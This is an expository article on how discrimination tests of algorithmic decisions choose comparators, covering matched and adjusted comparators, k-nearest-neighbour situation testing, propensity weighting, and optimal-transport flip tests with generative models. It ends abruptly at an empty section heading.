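# Counterfactual comparators in algorithmic discrimination testing: matched people, flip tests and generative models

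## Why discrimination tests need a comparator

Discrimination testing gathers evidence on whether a decision went against someone because of a characteristic such as sex or race. The decision might concern a job, a loan or a university place, and either a person or software might have made it. Testers need to know whether the result would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, but nobody can observe this. When a woman applies for a loan, for example, no record exists of the application she would have made as a man. Testers therefore use a similar person from another group, the *comparator*, as a stand-in. They check whether the comparator fared differently from the *complainant*, the real person whose treatment is in question.

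Machine learning models now make or inform many of the decisions in dispute. Other models can supply the comparator, by searching records for a close match or by generating a fictitious person, photograph or CV. The choice of comparator can determine whether the same decision about the same complainant is found to be discriminatory.

The complainant and comparator must differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. These attributes vary by country and often by sector. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the 1964 US employment statute covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and now pregnancy. The 1974 statute on credit also covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. A bank that rejects everyone with a short credit history may be treating them unfairly,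 but a short credit history is not a protected attribute.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes the two forms of discrimination that European Union law recognises. In *direct discrimination*, the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. In *indirect discrimination*, the decision-maker applies an apparently neutral criterion that puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage. If A is the protected attribute, X is a person's other features and Y is the decision, direct discrimination is A → Y and indirect discrimination is A → X → Y. A model that never receives anyone's sex can therefore still discriminate indirectly. In either case, a comparison supplies only *prima facie evidence*, which is enough for a court to presume discrimination unless the other side rebuts it.

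One common test does without a comparator. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable results across groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1),

where Ŷ is the model's output. It is easy to check, and it reveals little about any one person. A bank that approves 30% of men on merit and 30% of women by lottery satisfies it exactly, and the well-qualified woman who lost the lottery leaves no trace in the rates. Kusner and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests that look only at the average effect of a protected attribute: the average can be zero while half the people suffer strong discrimination and the other half enjoy strong favour. Anyone with an individual complaint needs a comparison at the level of the individual.

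### Comparators before machine learning

Social scientists were making comparators long before they had models to help. Ordinary survey data was poorly suited to this because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer. Audit studies tried to fix this by sending matched pairs of actors to real interviews. Researchers matched the actors on height, age, dialect and dress and trained them for days, but differences within pairs remained, the actors knew the purpose of the study, and the cost kept the number of pairs small. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented CVs instead of actors. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago, usually two stronger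 and two weaker CVs per advert. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker CV to carry distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh. CVs with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, they explain the gap.

Each employer in this experiment received different CVs, and the same CV carried a White name, such as Emily, for some adverts and a Black name, such as Lakisha, for others. The comparison therefore holds between the two groups of CVs as a whole. Álvarez and Ruggieri simplify this design when they describe it as sending one CV under two names to the same employer.

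### Clara, Mike and Vincent

Deciding who counts as similar is less simple than changing only the name on an invented CV suggests, as a small example from Álvarez and Ruggieri shows. A university grants tenure based only on number of publications. It turns down Clara, a researcher with 12 papers, and she complains of sex discrimination. The university also turned down Mike, who has 12 papers too, so her claim fails if he is the comparator.

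Clara, however, is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that women lose more working time to parenthood than men do. Suppose this loss can be measured and comes to about six papers. The man who resembles Clara is then one with as many papers as she would have had without the loss. Vincent has 18 papers and the university gave him tenure, so her claim succeeds with him as the comparator.

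The university is the same in both versions, and a rule of "tenure at 15 papers" would produce all three decisions. The disagreement is only about who counts as similar to Clara.

Mike is an *all-else-equal comparator* (in the literature, *ceteris paribus*): someone with the same other features as the complainant and a different protected attribute. Let the complainant have features x and protected attribute a, and the comparator x′ and a′. The condition is

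d(x, x′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′,

where d measures the distance between two sets of features and ε is the largest distance the tester will accept. The distance ignores the protected attribute. For Clara and Mike it is |12 − 12| = 0, the ideal case. For Clara and Vincent it is 6, and with any strict threshold Vincent drops out.

Vincent is an *adjusted comparator* (*mutatis mutandis*): someone whose other features match the complainant's after a correction for the estimated effect of the protected attribute. The condition looks almost the same,

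d*((x, a), (x′, a′)) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′,

but the new distance d* takes the protected attribute into account. Álvarez and Ruggieri suggest computing it in two steps. First a model g converts the complainant's features into the ones she would have had in the other group. Then the ordinary distance compares those with the candidate's, so that d*((x, a), (x′, a′)) = d(g(x, a), x′). In the example g turns Clara's 12 papers into 18, and |18 − 18| = 0. Now Mike is the one who is six papers away.

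The two comparators are the same when the protected attribute has no effect on the other features. For example, an orchestra that auditions players behind a screen judges only the sound, and if sex makes no difference to how people play, the sound needs no adjustment. When the attribute does affect other features, the comparators differ, and each has a built-in bias that is easy to miss.

Mike's comparison cannot reveal a difference if the university looks only at publications and applies its rule consistently, because every man with exactly 12 papers then gets the same answer as Clara. An exact all-else-equal comparator can expose a decision-maker who uses sex directly or relies on something missing from the recorded features. It cannot expose a neutral rule whose inputs already reflect the disadvantage, so it is close to useless for an indirect discrimination claim.

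The adjusted comparator has the opposite problem, because its result depends on the estimate of six extra papers. If the estimate were two, Clara's counterpart would have 14, and under a 15-paper rule he would fail as she did. Someone has to defend that estimate, and the university can fairly answer that it did not decide how the childcare was divided. Álvarez and Ruggieri decline to say which comparator is better, but in a companion paper, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), they prefer the adjusted one for anyone who regards sex and race as social constructs, categories that have shaped people's opportunities and so their records. Some legal scholars who share that premise go further and doubt that the "same" person of another race is a coherent idea at all.

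Both conditions still require the tester to choose a distance function, d. Non-discrimination law requires that similar people get similar treatment, but it does not settle who is similar. A distance function answers that question numerically, and may weigh a year of experience against a degree, or a grade against a test score. These weights are a judgement about what ought to count, even when software applies them to a million people.

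### Why one pair proves little

Clara would have a weak case with only one comparator, even a perfect one. Álvarez and Ruggieri compare testing for discrimination to checking whether a coin is fair, which takes more than one throw. A single difference in outcome might have arisen because the committee was tired when it read Clara's file, or because Vincent had a friend on the committee.

In the CV experiment, a single case is a poor guide to the overall result. Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted their results advert by advert. Employers treated the two sets of names equally at 88.1% of adverts, mostly by calling nobody. They favoured the White names at 8.4% of adverts and the Black names at 3.5%. Someone who picked one advert at random would most likely have seen no difference. At 46 of the 157 adverts that did show one, or nearly three in ten, the employer favoured the Black names, against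 the overall pattern. The overall gap is large and statistically significant, but it shows only when many adverts are counted together.

Tests therefore compare rates or probabilities. The quantity of interest is

δ = P(Y = y | X = x′, A = a′) − P(Y = y | X = x, A = a),

the probability of a given result y, say tenure, for people like the comparator, minus the probability of the same result for people like the complainant. To estimate it a tester needs many decisions about people near each of the two, or strong assumptions in place of the missing decisions.

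A fixed model returns the same answer to the same input every time, so its decisions don't vary with fatigue as a committee's can. But a single comparison still can't show whether the complainant's case belongs to a pattern or is an isolated quirk of the model. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* gives this as a second reason to compare groups: the individual claim should be representative of how the decision-maker treats people like her. Larger groups, however, include people who are less and less like the complainant. If the groups include everybody, the comparison becomes the demographic parity gap, which is no longer about her. A tester has to choose a group size between one pair and the whole population, and no formula determines it.

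### A different kind of counterfactual

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in machine learning that is easily confused with the first. A *counterfactual explanation* is found by searching for a change in the inputs that would have altered an unwelcome result, as in "the university would have granted tenure had you published three more papers". A discrimination test fixes the change in advance, from one group to another, and leaves the result open. The result may well stay the same, as it did with Mike. Clara could use a counterfactual explanation to learn how she might have won under the existing rule, but not to learn whether her sex was held against her. Álvarez and Ruggieri mention a proposal to rename such explanations "contrastive", which would reduce the confusion.

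### The law school data

Much of the research on comparators uses one set of records, which Kusner and colleagues made popular. It lists the race, sex, undergraduate grades, first-year law school grades and LSAT (the standard entrance test) scores of 21,790 US law students. The records originally come from Wightman's (1998) *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, which followed students who entered 163 law schools in autumn 1991, to find out how graduates of different ethnic groups fared in the bar exam. Researchers still test new methods on these records, most recently in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026).

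Later papers often call these people "applicants", which is misleading because all of them had already enrolled. The data therefore contain no rejections, and anyone studying admissions has to supply their own rule. Álvarez and Ruggieri admit anyone for whom 0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × LSAT score exceeds 20.8, a cutoff they take from the median entrant to Yale. The LSAT score almost entirely determines who is admitted, despite its smaller weight, because it runs to 48 in these data while grades run only to 4. The rule admits only 505 people, or 2.3%.

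The same rule fails demographic parity, even though it doesn't use applicants' sex. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* reports that 0.8% of female and 1.5% of male applicants succeed, but those figures add up to the overall 2.3%, so they must be shares of all applicants rather than rates within each sex. Since 43.8% of the people in the data are women, the rule admits roughly 1.8% of the women and 2.7% of the men. The researchers wrote the rule themselves, so any findings of discrimination from this set-up apply to that rule and not to a real law school.

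### Found or generated

The complainant must be a real person, but both distance conditions allow a fictitious comparator. A tester can find a *matched comparator* among people the decision-maker has already judged, or create a *generated comparator* who never applied. This choice is separate from whether the comparator is all-else-equal or adjusted. Mike and Vincent are both matched comparators, one all-else-equal and the other adjusted. The CVs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study were invented and kept all else equal, at least on average.

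A matched comparator is a real person about whom a decision has already been made, but the records may hold nobody similar enough to the complainant, and this becomes more likely as the tester matches on more features. The tester can generate a comparator instead, but nobody has made a decision about a person who does not exist. Human decision-makers, such as a tenure committee, are unlikely to reconvene to consider an invented candidate. If the decision-maker is a model, the tester can get the missing decision by running the model on the generated comparator.

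## Matching real people in records of past decisions

A lender's files may hold thousands of past applicants, any of whom could serve as a comparator. Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention*, worked out a way to search such files. They took the idea from a legal practice. In *situation testing*, someone who suspects discrimination sends out pairs of testers, alike except for the protected attribute, to apply for the same job or loan. The version for data sends nobody out and looks for people who have already applied. It has four steps:

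1. Take a complainant, say a woman whose loan application the bank rejected.
2. Among the other women in the records, find the k who resemble her most.
3. Among the men, find the k who resemble her most.
4. Work out the share of each group that the bank rejected, p₁ for the women and p₂ for the men, and subtract: δ = p₁ − p₂.

If δ exceeds a threshold the tester set beforehand, the result counts as prima facie evidence of discrimination. The men are the matched, all-else-equal comparators, and the women show how the bank usually treats women like her.

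### Measuring who is close

Loan records mix numbers, such as income, with categories, such as whether someone rents or owns a home. *Gower's distance*, which the statistician John Gower introduced in 1971, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them:

d(x, x′) = Σ wⱼ dⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j. For a numeric feature, dⱼ is the gap between the two people's values divided by the feature's range in the records. For a categorical feature, dⱼ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. If either person's value is missing, the calculation skips that feature.

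Suppose Ana earns €30,000, has spent four years in her job and rents her home. Incomes in the records run from €20,000 to €100,000, and time in a job runs from 0 to 20 years. One man earns €38,000, has six years in his job and also rents. With equal weights, his distance from Ana is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067. Another man matches Ana on income and years but owns his home, so his distance is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.333. Equal weights count the difference between renting and owning as much as the whole gap between the lowest and highest incomes, so they are not neutral here. If the tester gives income a weight of 0.70, years 0.25 and housing 0.05, the homeowner becomes the closer match, with a distance of 0.05 against the renter's 0.095.

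The income gap also depends on the range of incomes in the data. Adding a single applicant who earns €1 million reduces the gap between Ana and the first man from 0.1 to about 0.008, even though nothing about either of them has changed.

### How many neighbours

Say k is 10, and the bank rejected 7 of the 10 women nearest to Ana and 3 of the 10 men. Then δ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

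δ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)/k] = 0.4 ± 0.402.

The interval runs from just below zero to 0.80, so a gap of 40 percentage points is only just compatible with no difference. If the bank had rejected one more of the women, the interval would have run from 0.12 to 0.88, and Ana would have had evidence of a difference.

A larger k narrows the interval. With 40 neighbours on each side and the same rates, it would run from 0.20 to 0.60. But the extra neighbours are less like Ana, and if the rates changed to 60% and 40%, the interval would again include zero. A tester who tries several values of k and reports only the most striking result can produce a finding from weak evidence, so k, like the threshold, needs to be fixed in advance.

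Testing everyone creates a similar problem. If a bank rejected 1,000 women and discriminated against none of them, about 25 would still have an interval entirely above zero by chance. This matters more when a regulator searches the files for victims than when one woman brings a complaint.

### Letting a causal graph choose the features

*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that a drawback of individual tests is the need to define a distance between people. Lenders and Calders address this by learning the weights in that distance from the data. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu instead used a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

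Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, illustrate the idea with seven invented university applicants. The complainant, a woman with a B, applied for computer science and was rejected. The records also give height and weight, and she is low on both. If all the features count, the nearest man is an applicant to electrical engineering with the same grade, height and weight. The university rejected him too, so her claim fails. But in the causal graph, only subject and grade (and possibly sex) have arrows into the decision. Without height and weight, the nearest man is a tall, heavy applicant for computer science with a B, whom the university admitted.

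The graph also sets the weights. Among the computer science applicants, half of those with an A got in, half of those with a B, and nobody with a C. A and B are therefore closer together than B and C, although each pair is one grade apart. The distance formula multiplies two things for each direct cause of the decision and adds up the results:

d(q, q′) = Σ CE(qₖ, q′ₖ) × VD(qₖ, q′ₖ).

VD is the ordinary difference between two people's values of cause k, as in Gower's distance. CE is the estimated effect on the decision of changing one value to the other with everything else held fixed.

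This is better than guessing, but the weights now come from the decision-maker's own past behaviour. If the university quietly preferred tall applicants, the graph would have an arrow from height to the decision, so the method would match on height and compare a short woman only with short men. A dubious criterion would become part of the definition of similarity because the university had used it. Zhang and Wu confine the method to direct discrimination, where this is less of a problem. They also assume that the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it.

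Zhang and colleagues tested the method on one real dataset and reported good accuracy and speed. Real records don't show who suffered discrimination, so the accuracy of any method of this kind has to be measured against some substitute for that information.

### Weighting the men by their resemblance to the women

Even close neighbours differ a little, and the differences can all run one way. If the women near Ana work slightly shorter hours than the men near her, hours may explain part of the gap. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning*, correct for this with a *propensity score*, e(x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to the protected group. They estimate it by logistic regression from features that correlate with both sex and the decision. Each man near the complainant then counts with weight

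w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

A man with a score of 0.5 counts once, while a man whose record looks more like a woman's, with a score of 0.8, counts four times.

In their own example, the 15 nearest neighbours of a rejected woman, of either sex, are 7 women, 4 of them with a negative decision, and 8 men, 3 of them with a negative decision. The plain difference is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. If the five successful men each score 0.8 and the other three score 0.5, the men's weighted rejection rate falls to 3/(3 + 20) and the difference rises to 0.441. If the five successful men score 0 instead, they drop out, every remaining man has a negative decision, and the difference becomes 4/7 − 1 = −0.429. Depending on the scores, the same 15 decisions can show serious discrimination against women or serious favouritism towards them.

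Qureshi and colleagues tried the method on two public sets of US records, Adult and Census Income, with k set to 15. In almost every band of propensity scores, the plain difference overstated both discrimination and favouritism, more so in Census Income. They then fitted a regression tree, which splits people into ever smaller groups, to find where the gaps were largest. The average weighted gap was 17.9 percentage points among the low-income women in Census Income and 35.6 points in the worst-affected group, which was defined by occupation, industry and household status.

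The "decision" in both datasets is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, which results from the choices of many employers and of the person. The gaps therefore reflect a labour market and can't support a complaint against any particular person or institution.

Zhang and Wu object to propensity scores because the scores remove bias only if, among people with the same recorded features, group membership is unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. Adding more features does not guarantee this and can increase the bias, and the tester needs causal knowledge to tell which has happened. Qureshi and colleagues accept that the assumption is hard to establish, but they argue that drawing a causal graph becomes unmanageable with many features, whereas the work their method requires grows only in proportion to the number of features. Both sides are right, and the method of Qureshi and colleagues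 takes less work because it skips the hardest part, which is establishing whether the assumption holds.

### When nobody is close

Basic situation testing compares the complainant with the nearest neighbours in the records, however different they are. Close matches quickly become rarer as the number of features grows. Six features with five possible values each make 15,625 combinations, so a bank with 10,000 past applicants has fewer people than combinations. The test needs several people of each sex close to the complainant.

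Propensity weights can hide the shortage of comparable men. A man with a score of 0.99 counts 99 times, so one unusual man can determine the estimated outcome for "men like Ana". Qureshi and colleagues advise against using so many features that most scores are exactly zero or one, and they remove any feature that nearly duplicates the protected attribute. Because they take the 15 nearest people of either sex, a woman in an overwhelmingly female occupation may have no men among them.

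The alternative is to set a maximum distance and exclude anyone whose nearest match lies beyond it. This is more honest than using bad matches, but it changes whom the test covers. The excluded women are those whose records look least like any man's, and they may well include the people whose working lives have been most affected by their sex.

### Matched borrowers in credit models

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use a maximum distance of this kind in a study of credit models. They pair each person with the nearest real member of the other group, measuring distance only on financial features such as income and debt, and require both to have the same recorded outcome. They object to simply changing the protected attribute in someone's record because the result may be a person who is rare or absent in the real population. They expressly disclaim causal validity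 and present the match as a stand-in, not as what the person would have been in the other group.

Situation testing compares two groups' results, but Popoola and Sheppard also test whether the features contributed differently to the same result. They use *integrated gradients*, a technique that divides a model's output among its inputs by adding up how sensitive the output is to each input along a straight path from a reference person to the person being assessed. The reference person is the average of those in the complainant's own group who had the same outcome. Each person in a pair gets a vector of contributions, one per feature. Popoola and Sheppard scale both vectors to length one and take half the distance between them as a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).

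Popoola and Sheppard trained neural networks on 1,000 German credit records, the Adult data, US mortgage records from 2024 and a synthetic dataset. With ordinary training on the German data, about 68% of people got the same result as their match but by a different weighting of features, which the researchers call hidden bias. Roughly another quarter differed in both result and weighting. Three standard methods for making results fairer raised the share with hidden bias to about 90%. The researchers' own method, which penalises differences in weighting during training, reduced it to 17% on the German data and from 51% to 1% on the mortgage data.

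Popoola and Sheppard are right to warn that equal results can coexist with unequal treatment, but their percentages are less reliable. Matched people differ in features other than the protected attribute, and those differences alone can produce different contributions. In the synthetic data, the correct answer depended only on financial features generated independently of group. A model trained on that data was unlikely to learn to treat the groups differently, yet ordinary training still put 39% of people in the hidden-bias category. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches leave some residual score. A useful check would be to recalculate the score after matching each person with the nearest member of their *own* group, a control that situation testing already includes.

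Requiring matched people to have equal outcomes is also awkward. Popoola and Sheppard use this requirement to compare people of equal creditworthiness, but their notation gives loan approval as the example of a favourable outcome. Mortgage disclosure records likewise show the lender's decision, not whether the borrower would have repaid. If a lender wrongly rejected a Black applicant, the procedure looks for a White applicant whom a lender also rejected, so the match depends on the disputed decision. Popoola and Sheppard also define "financial" features loosely, including age and number of dependants for the German data.

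Popoola and Sheppard trained every model themselves, so their results aren't direct evidence about any system that a lender uses. Qureshi and colleagues ran their tests on public benchmark data too. Ruggieri and Turini argue in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that practitioners and legal scholars will accept such methods only if researchers can supply case studies. Tests on benchmark data don't provide the case studies they call for.

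### What the decision-maker saw and the records omit

The records so far have contained everything relevant, but records often don't. Another invented university from Zhang and Wu admits 25% of women and 35% of men with low test scores, and 55% of women and 65% of men with high scores. If the records hold only sex, score and result, matching on score shows a 10-point gap against women at both score levels. Yet the university treats the sexes identically within each subject. Computer science admits 20% of low scorers and 50% of high scorers, while electrical engineering admits 40% and 70%. The gap arises because three-quarters of the women applied to computer science and three-quarters of the men applied to electrical engineering.

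The economist James Heckman (1998) argued in *Detecting Discrimination* that audit studies with matched actors can mislead even when the two groups are equal *on average* in whatever the auditor doesn't observe. The same argument applies to any matched comparison, including one drawn from records. Heckman (2018), a set of lecture slides also titled *Detecting Discrimination*, lays out the model. An employer judges each applicant on X₁ + X₂ and hires anyone who reaches a bar c. The auditor has matched applicants on X₁, say the CV, but can't see X₂, such as manner at interview, which the employer can. Suppose X₂ averages zero in both groups but varies more among Black applicants, with a variance of 2.25 against 1. If X₂ follows a normal distribution, the chances of a job are as follows.

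| CV relative to the White bar | White applicants | Black applicants, same bar | Black applicants, bar 0.25 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below | 15.9% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Level with it | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| One unit above | 84.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

In the third column the employer doesn't discriminate, but an auditor who uses strong CVs would find a gap of about nine points against Black applicants, and one who uses weak CVs would find a similar gap in their favour. This happens because X₂ varies more among Black applicants, so exceptionally good and exceptionally bad values are both more common. A weak candidate needs an exceptionally good X₂ to reach the bar, while a strong candidate fails only with an exceptionally bad one. In the last column the employer does discriminate, by holding Black applicants to a higher standard, but an audit with weak CVs would still show them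 doing better than White applicants.

Heckman also thought that the audits of the time showed little discrimination, even if their method was sound. In Chicago, only the White tester got a job in 9.6% of paired audits, and only the Black tester did in 4.5%. In Denver, the Black tester was more often the only one to get a job. But in Washington the White tester alone succeeded 46 times and the Black tester alone 14 times, which is not a small difference. The argument about variance is much stronger than this reading of the results.

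*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2010) offers a partial remedy by showing how to recover an unbiased estimate when the invented applicants vary in characteristics that affect hiring. The table suggests why this variation helps. Under the same bar, going from a weak CV to a strong one raises a White applicant's chances by 68 points and a Black applicant's by about 50. An auditor needs CVs of more than one quality to measure the difference between these increases, which carries information about the unequal spread.

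Auditors can answer Heckman's objection more directly when they test an algorithm. An employer may react to a handshake, but a model can use only the inputs it receives, and an auditor may be able to obtain them all. Álvarez and Ruggieri expect the dataset to contain all the relevant information the classifier used. If it does, X₂ has no effect on the model's decision, so its unequal variance cannot distort the comparison.

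The reply applies only to decisions that the model made, but Álvarez and Ruggieri also intend their tests for the human decisions that the model learned from. Even for the model's decisions, an outside auditor may get only some of the inputs, and a loan officer may override the model for reasons that aren't in the data. An auditor who has both the full inputs and the model can run the model on any applicant, real or invented, and so has less need to search for a match.

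### Features that already carry the disadvantage

Complete records can mislead in a different way. The problem of Clara and Mike, Álvarez and Ruggieri's two researchers with 12 papers each, can recur throughout a bank's lending decisions. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns at least €40,000, and employers pay women 10% less than men for the same work. A woman whose job would pay a man between €40,000 and about €44,400 is then refused a loan she would have got on a man's salary. Situation testing compares her with men who earn the same as she does. They are refused too, so the test flags none of these women, however good the data and close the matches.

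Improving the match makes this problem worse. When Qureshi and colleagues adjust for working hours, they treat hours as a *confounder* that distorts the comparison. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and working hours do not cause a person's sex. If sex affects hours and hours affect pay, then hours are a step on the indirect path A → X → Y, and adjusting for them removes the effect along that path from the comparison. Qureshi and colleagues accept this and say that they deal only with direct discrimination.

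The best-known case of this kind is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. Men had a much higher admission rate overall, but within departments there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. Qureshi and colleagues and Zhang and Wu both treat this as showing that the university did not discriminate. The rates within departments refute the charge that departments preferred men, but they can't explain why women applied where they did, or why the departments they chose had so few places for the number of applicants.

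Whether matching on a feature is justified depends largely on who produced it. The bank, like Clara's university, can argue that the disadvantage arose elsewhere. An employer that promotes people on its own managers' appraisal scores cannot, because if those managers mark women down, matching on the scores hides the employer's own direct discrimination. A tester can leave such a feature out, but then loses any real information it held about performance. Álvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual situation testing instead adjusts how the male comparators are chosen, which requires a causal model to determine the adjustment.

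## Flip tests with optimal transport

A tester can adjust a comparator without a causal model by using each person's rank within their own group. Suppose five women and five men apply for a job that requires four years' experience. The tester ranks each group from least to most experienced and pairs each woman with the man of the same rank.

| Woman's experience (years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
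| Paired man's experience (years) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Result | neither hired | only the man hired | only the man hired | both hired | both hired |

The women with two and three years' experience *flip*, meaning that they fail but their counterparts succeed. Nobody flips the other way. A tester who kept all else equal would compare the woman with two years to the man with two years, whom the employer also rejects. Pairing by rank compares her with the man with four years, because each is second from the bottom of their group.

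Vincent, the adjusted comparator in the tenure example, depended on an estimate of how many fewer papers Clara had written because of motherhood. Pairing by rank needs no such estimate. It adjusts for the whole gap between the men's and the women's experience, whatever its cause, so it supports causal conclusions only under extra assumptions.

This is the simplest case of *optimal transport*, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *FlipTest*, made it the basis of a discrimination test for models that give yes-or-no answers. With one feature, the counterpart of a woman with x years' experience has

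T(x) = F_M⁻¹(F_W(x))

years. F_W(x) is the share of women with x years or fewer, and F_M⁻¹ converts that share back into years on the men's scale. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, note that this pairing is the cheapest one whenever the cost is strictly convex, which means that each extra year of difference costs more than the last.

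### Pairing people on several features

People who differ in several features have no single order, so the tester has to search for the cheapest pairing. Let S be a sample of n women and S′ a sample of n men. The task, which the mathematician Gaspard Monge first posed in 1781, is to find the one-to-one pairing f that minimises the average cost

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where c(x, x′) measures how different two people are. Each man serves as a counterpart exactly once. In situation testing, by contrast, one man can be the nearest neighbour of many women and another man of none. If the groups differ in size, the tester can assign counterparts with probabilities instead.

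A computer can find the exact answer by *linear programming*, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints. Let tᵢⱼ be 1 if woman i is paired with man j and 0 otherwise. The program minimises Σ cᵢⱼtᵢⱼ under the constraint that each person is in exactly one pair.

Black and colleagues add up the differences between two people across all features and square the total:

c(x, x′) = (Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|)².

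They chose this cost function because it gave reliable results in their experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Their method also works with other cost functions.

The choice of cost function matters even with five women and one feature. Without squaring, pairing the applicants in order gives a total difference of 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 years. Another pairing has the same total. It matches the women with two and five years' experience to men with exactly the same experience, and the women with one, three and eight years to the men with four, six and nine. Two women still flip, but they are now the women with one and three years' experience. Squaring the differences favours pairing in order, 11 against 19, while taking their square roots favours the other pairing. Whether the woman with two years' experience appears to be a victim therefore depends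 on the cost function.

### Flipsets and transparency reports

Let h(x) be the model's output for a person, either 1 or 0, and let G(x) be that person's counterpart. The *flipset* contains everyone whose output differs from their counterpart's, and it has two parts:

F⁺ = {x in S : h(x) > h(G(x))}

F⁻ = {x in S : h(x) < h(G(x))}.

People in the positive flipset, F⁺, get a 1 while their counterparts get a 0. If 1 means a job, F⁺ contains the advantaged women and the negative flipset, F⁻, contains the disadvantaged ones. If 1 means "high risk of violent crime", F⁺ contains the disadvantaged people.

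A *transparency report* describes how the people in a flipset differ from their counterparts. For each feature, it gives the average of x − G(x) and the average sign of that difference, which is +1 or −1 if every person differs from their counterpart in the same direction. It then ranks the features by the absolute value of each average. In the job example, the two women in the negative flipset have two years less experience than their counterparts, so the average difference is −2 and the average sign is −1. Black and colleagues also compare the flipset with the rest of the group to find out which kinds of people flip.

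### Why the net count adds nothing

Black and colleagues prove that the two flipsets are the same size exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity on the sample. Say the model gives a 1 to P of the n women and to P′ of the n men, and in a of the pairs both people get a 1. The other P − a women with a 1 have counterparts with a 0, so they make up the positive flipset. Each man belongs to exactly one pair, so in P′ − a pairs the man has a 1 and the woman a 0. Those women make up the negative flipset. Subtracting gives

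|F⁺| − |F⁻| = (P − a) − (P′ − a) = P − P′,

which is zero exactly when P = P′. In the job example, 0 − 2 = 2 − 4.

The proof does not use the cost function, so any one-to-one pairing, even a random one, gives the same difference. Black and colleagues suggest comparing the sizes of the flipsets as a simple test of group fairness, but comparing the two hiring rates is simpler and gives the same answer. The flip test adds information about who flips and how many people flip in each direction, both of which depend on the cost function.

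Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Fairness Through Matching* that if a model gives two groups the same distribution of scores, some pairing always exists in which both members of every pair get the same score. The tester can find it by sorting each group by score and pairing people in order. A company with such a model could therefore always present a pairing in which nobody flips. Kim and colleagues also prove the reverse, that a model that treats both members of every pair alike will be fair at group level, however absurd the pairs are.

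They recommend pairing people who have similar features. Similar people are more likely to belong to the same subset, such as people over 60, so a model that treats each pair alike is more likely to be fair within that subset. This is a good reason to prefer pairing by similarity to pairing at random, but it doesn't settle how to measure similarity.

### Replacing the pairing with a generator

Computing the exact pairing for 10,000 women and 10,000 men requires solving a linear program with 100 million unknowns. The solution provides no counterpart for a woman outside the sample, and a woman's counterpart can change greatly when the tester draws a new sample of other people.

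Black and colleagues therefore approximate the pairing with a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The *generator* produces artificial records, and the *discriminator* scores records by how artificial they look. Generators usually start from random numbers, but this one starts from a real woman's record and turns it into a man's. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

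L_G = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x)),

where D is the discriminator's score. The first term falls as the generated men become harder to distinguish from real ones. Black and colleagues added the second term, which falls as each man becomes more similar to the woman he came from. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

If the generator reproduced the men in the sample exactly, the first term of L_G would be the same for every pairing of men with women. Minimising L_G would then minimise the cost and give the exact optimal pairing. As Black and colleagues say, no real generator achieves this, so the proof motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

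The approximation also replaces the matched comparator that exact pairing finds with a generated one. Black and colleagues stress that their generated people resemble real members of the other group, which may not be true of profiles made by changing only the recorded sex.

To compare the stability of exact pairing and the generator, they mapped a normal distribution to itself, so each person's correct counterpart was that same person. They kept one person fixed, redrew the other people 100 times in samples of 500, and recorded how much the fixed person's counterpart moved. The generator's counterparts moved much less than those from exact pairing, and somewhat less than those from another approximation, by Seguy and colleagues. Unlike the generator, exact pairing also pulled an unusual person's counterpart towards the average, more strongly as the number of features grew.

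This test favours the generator, because λ penalises any change to a person's record and the correct output was an unchanged record. It is weaker evidence that the generator works for groups that really differ, where it has to change records by the right amount.

### How much flipping is noise

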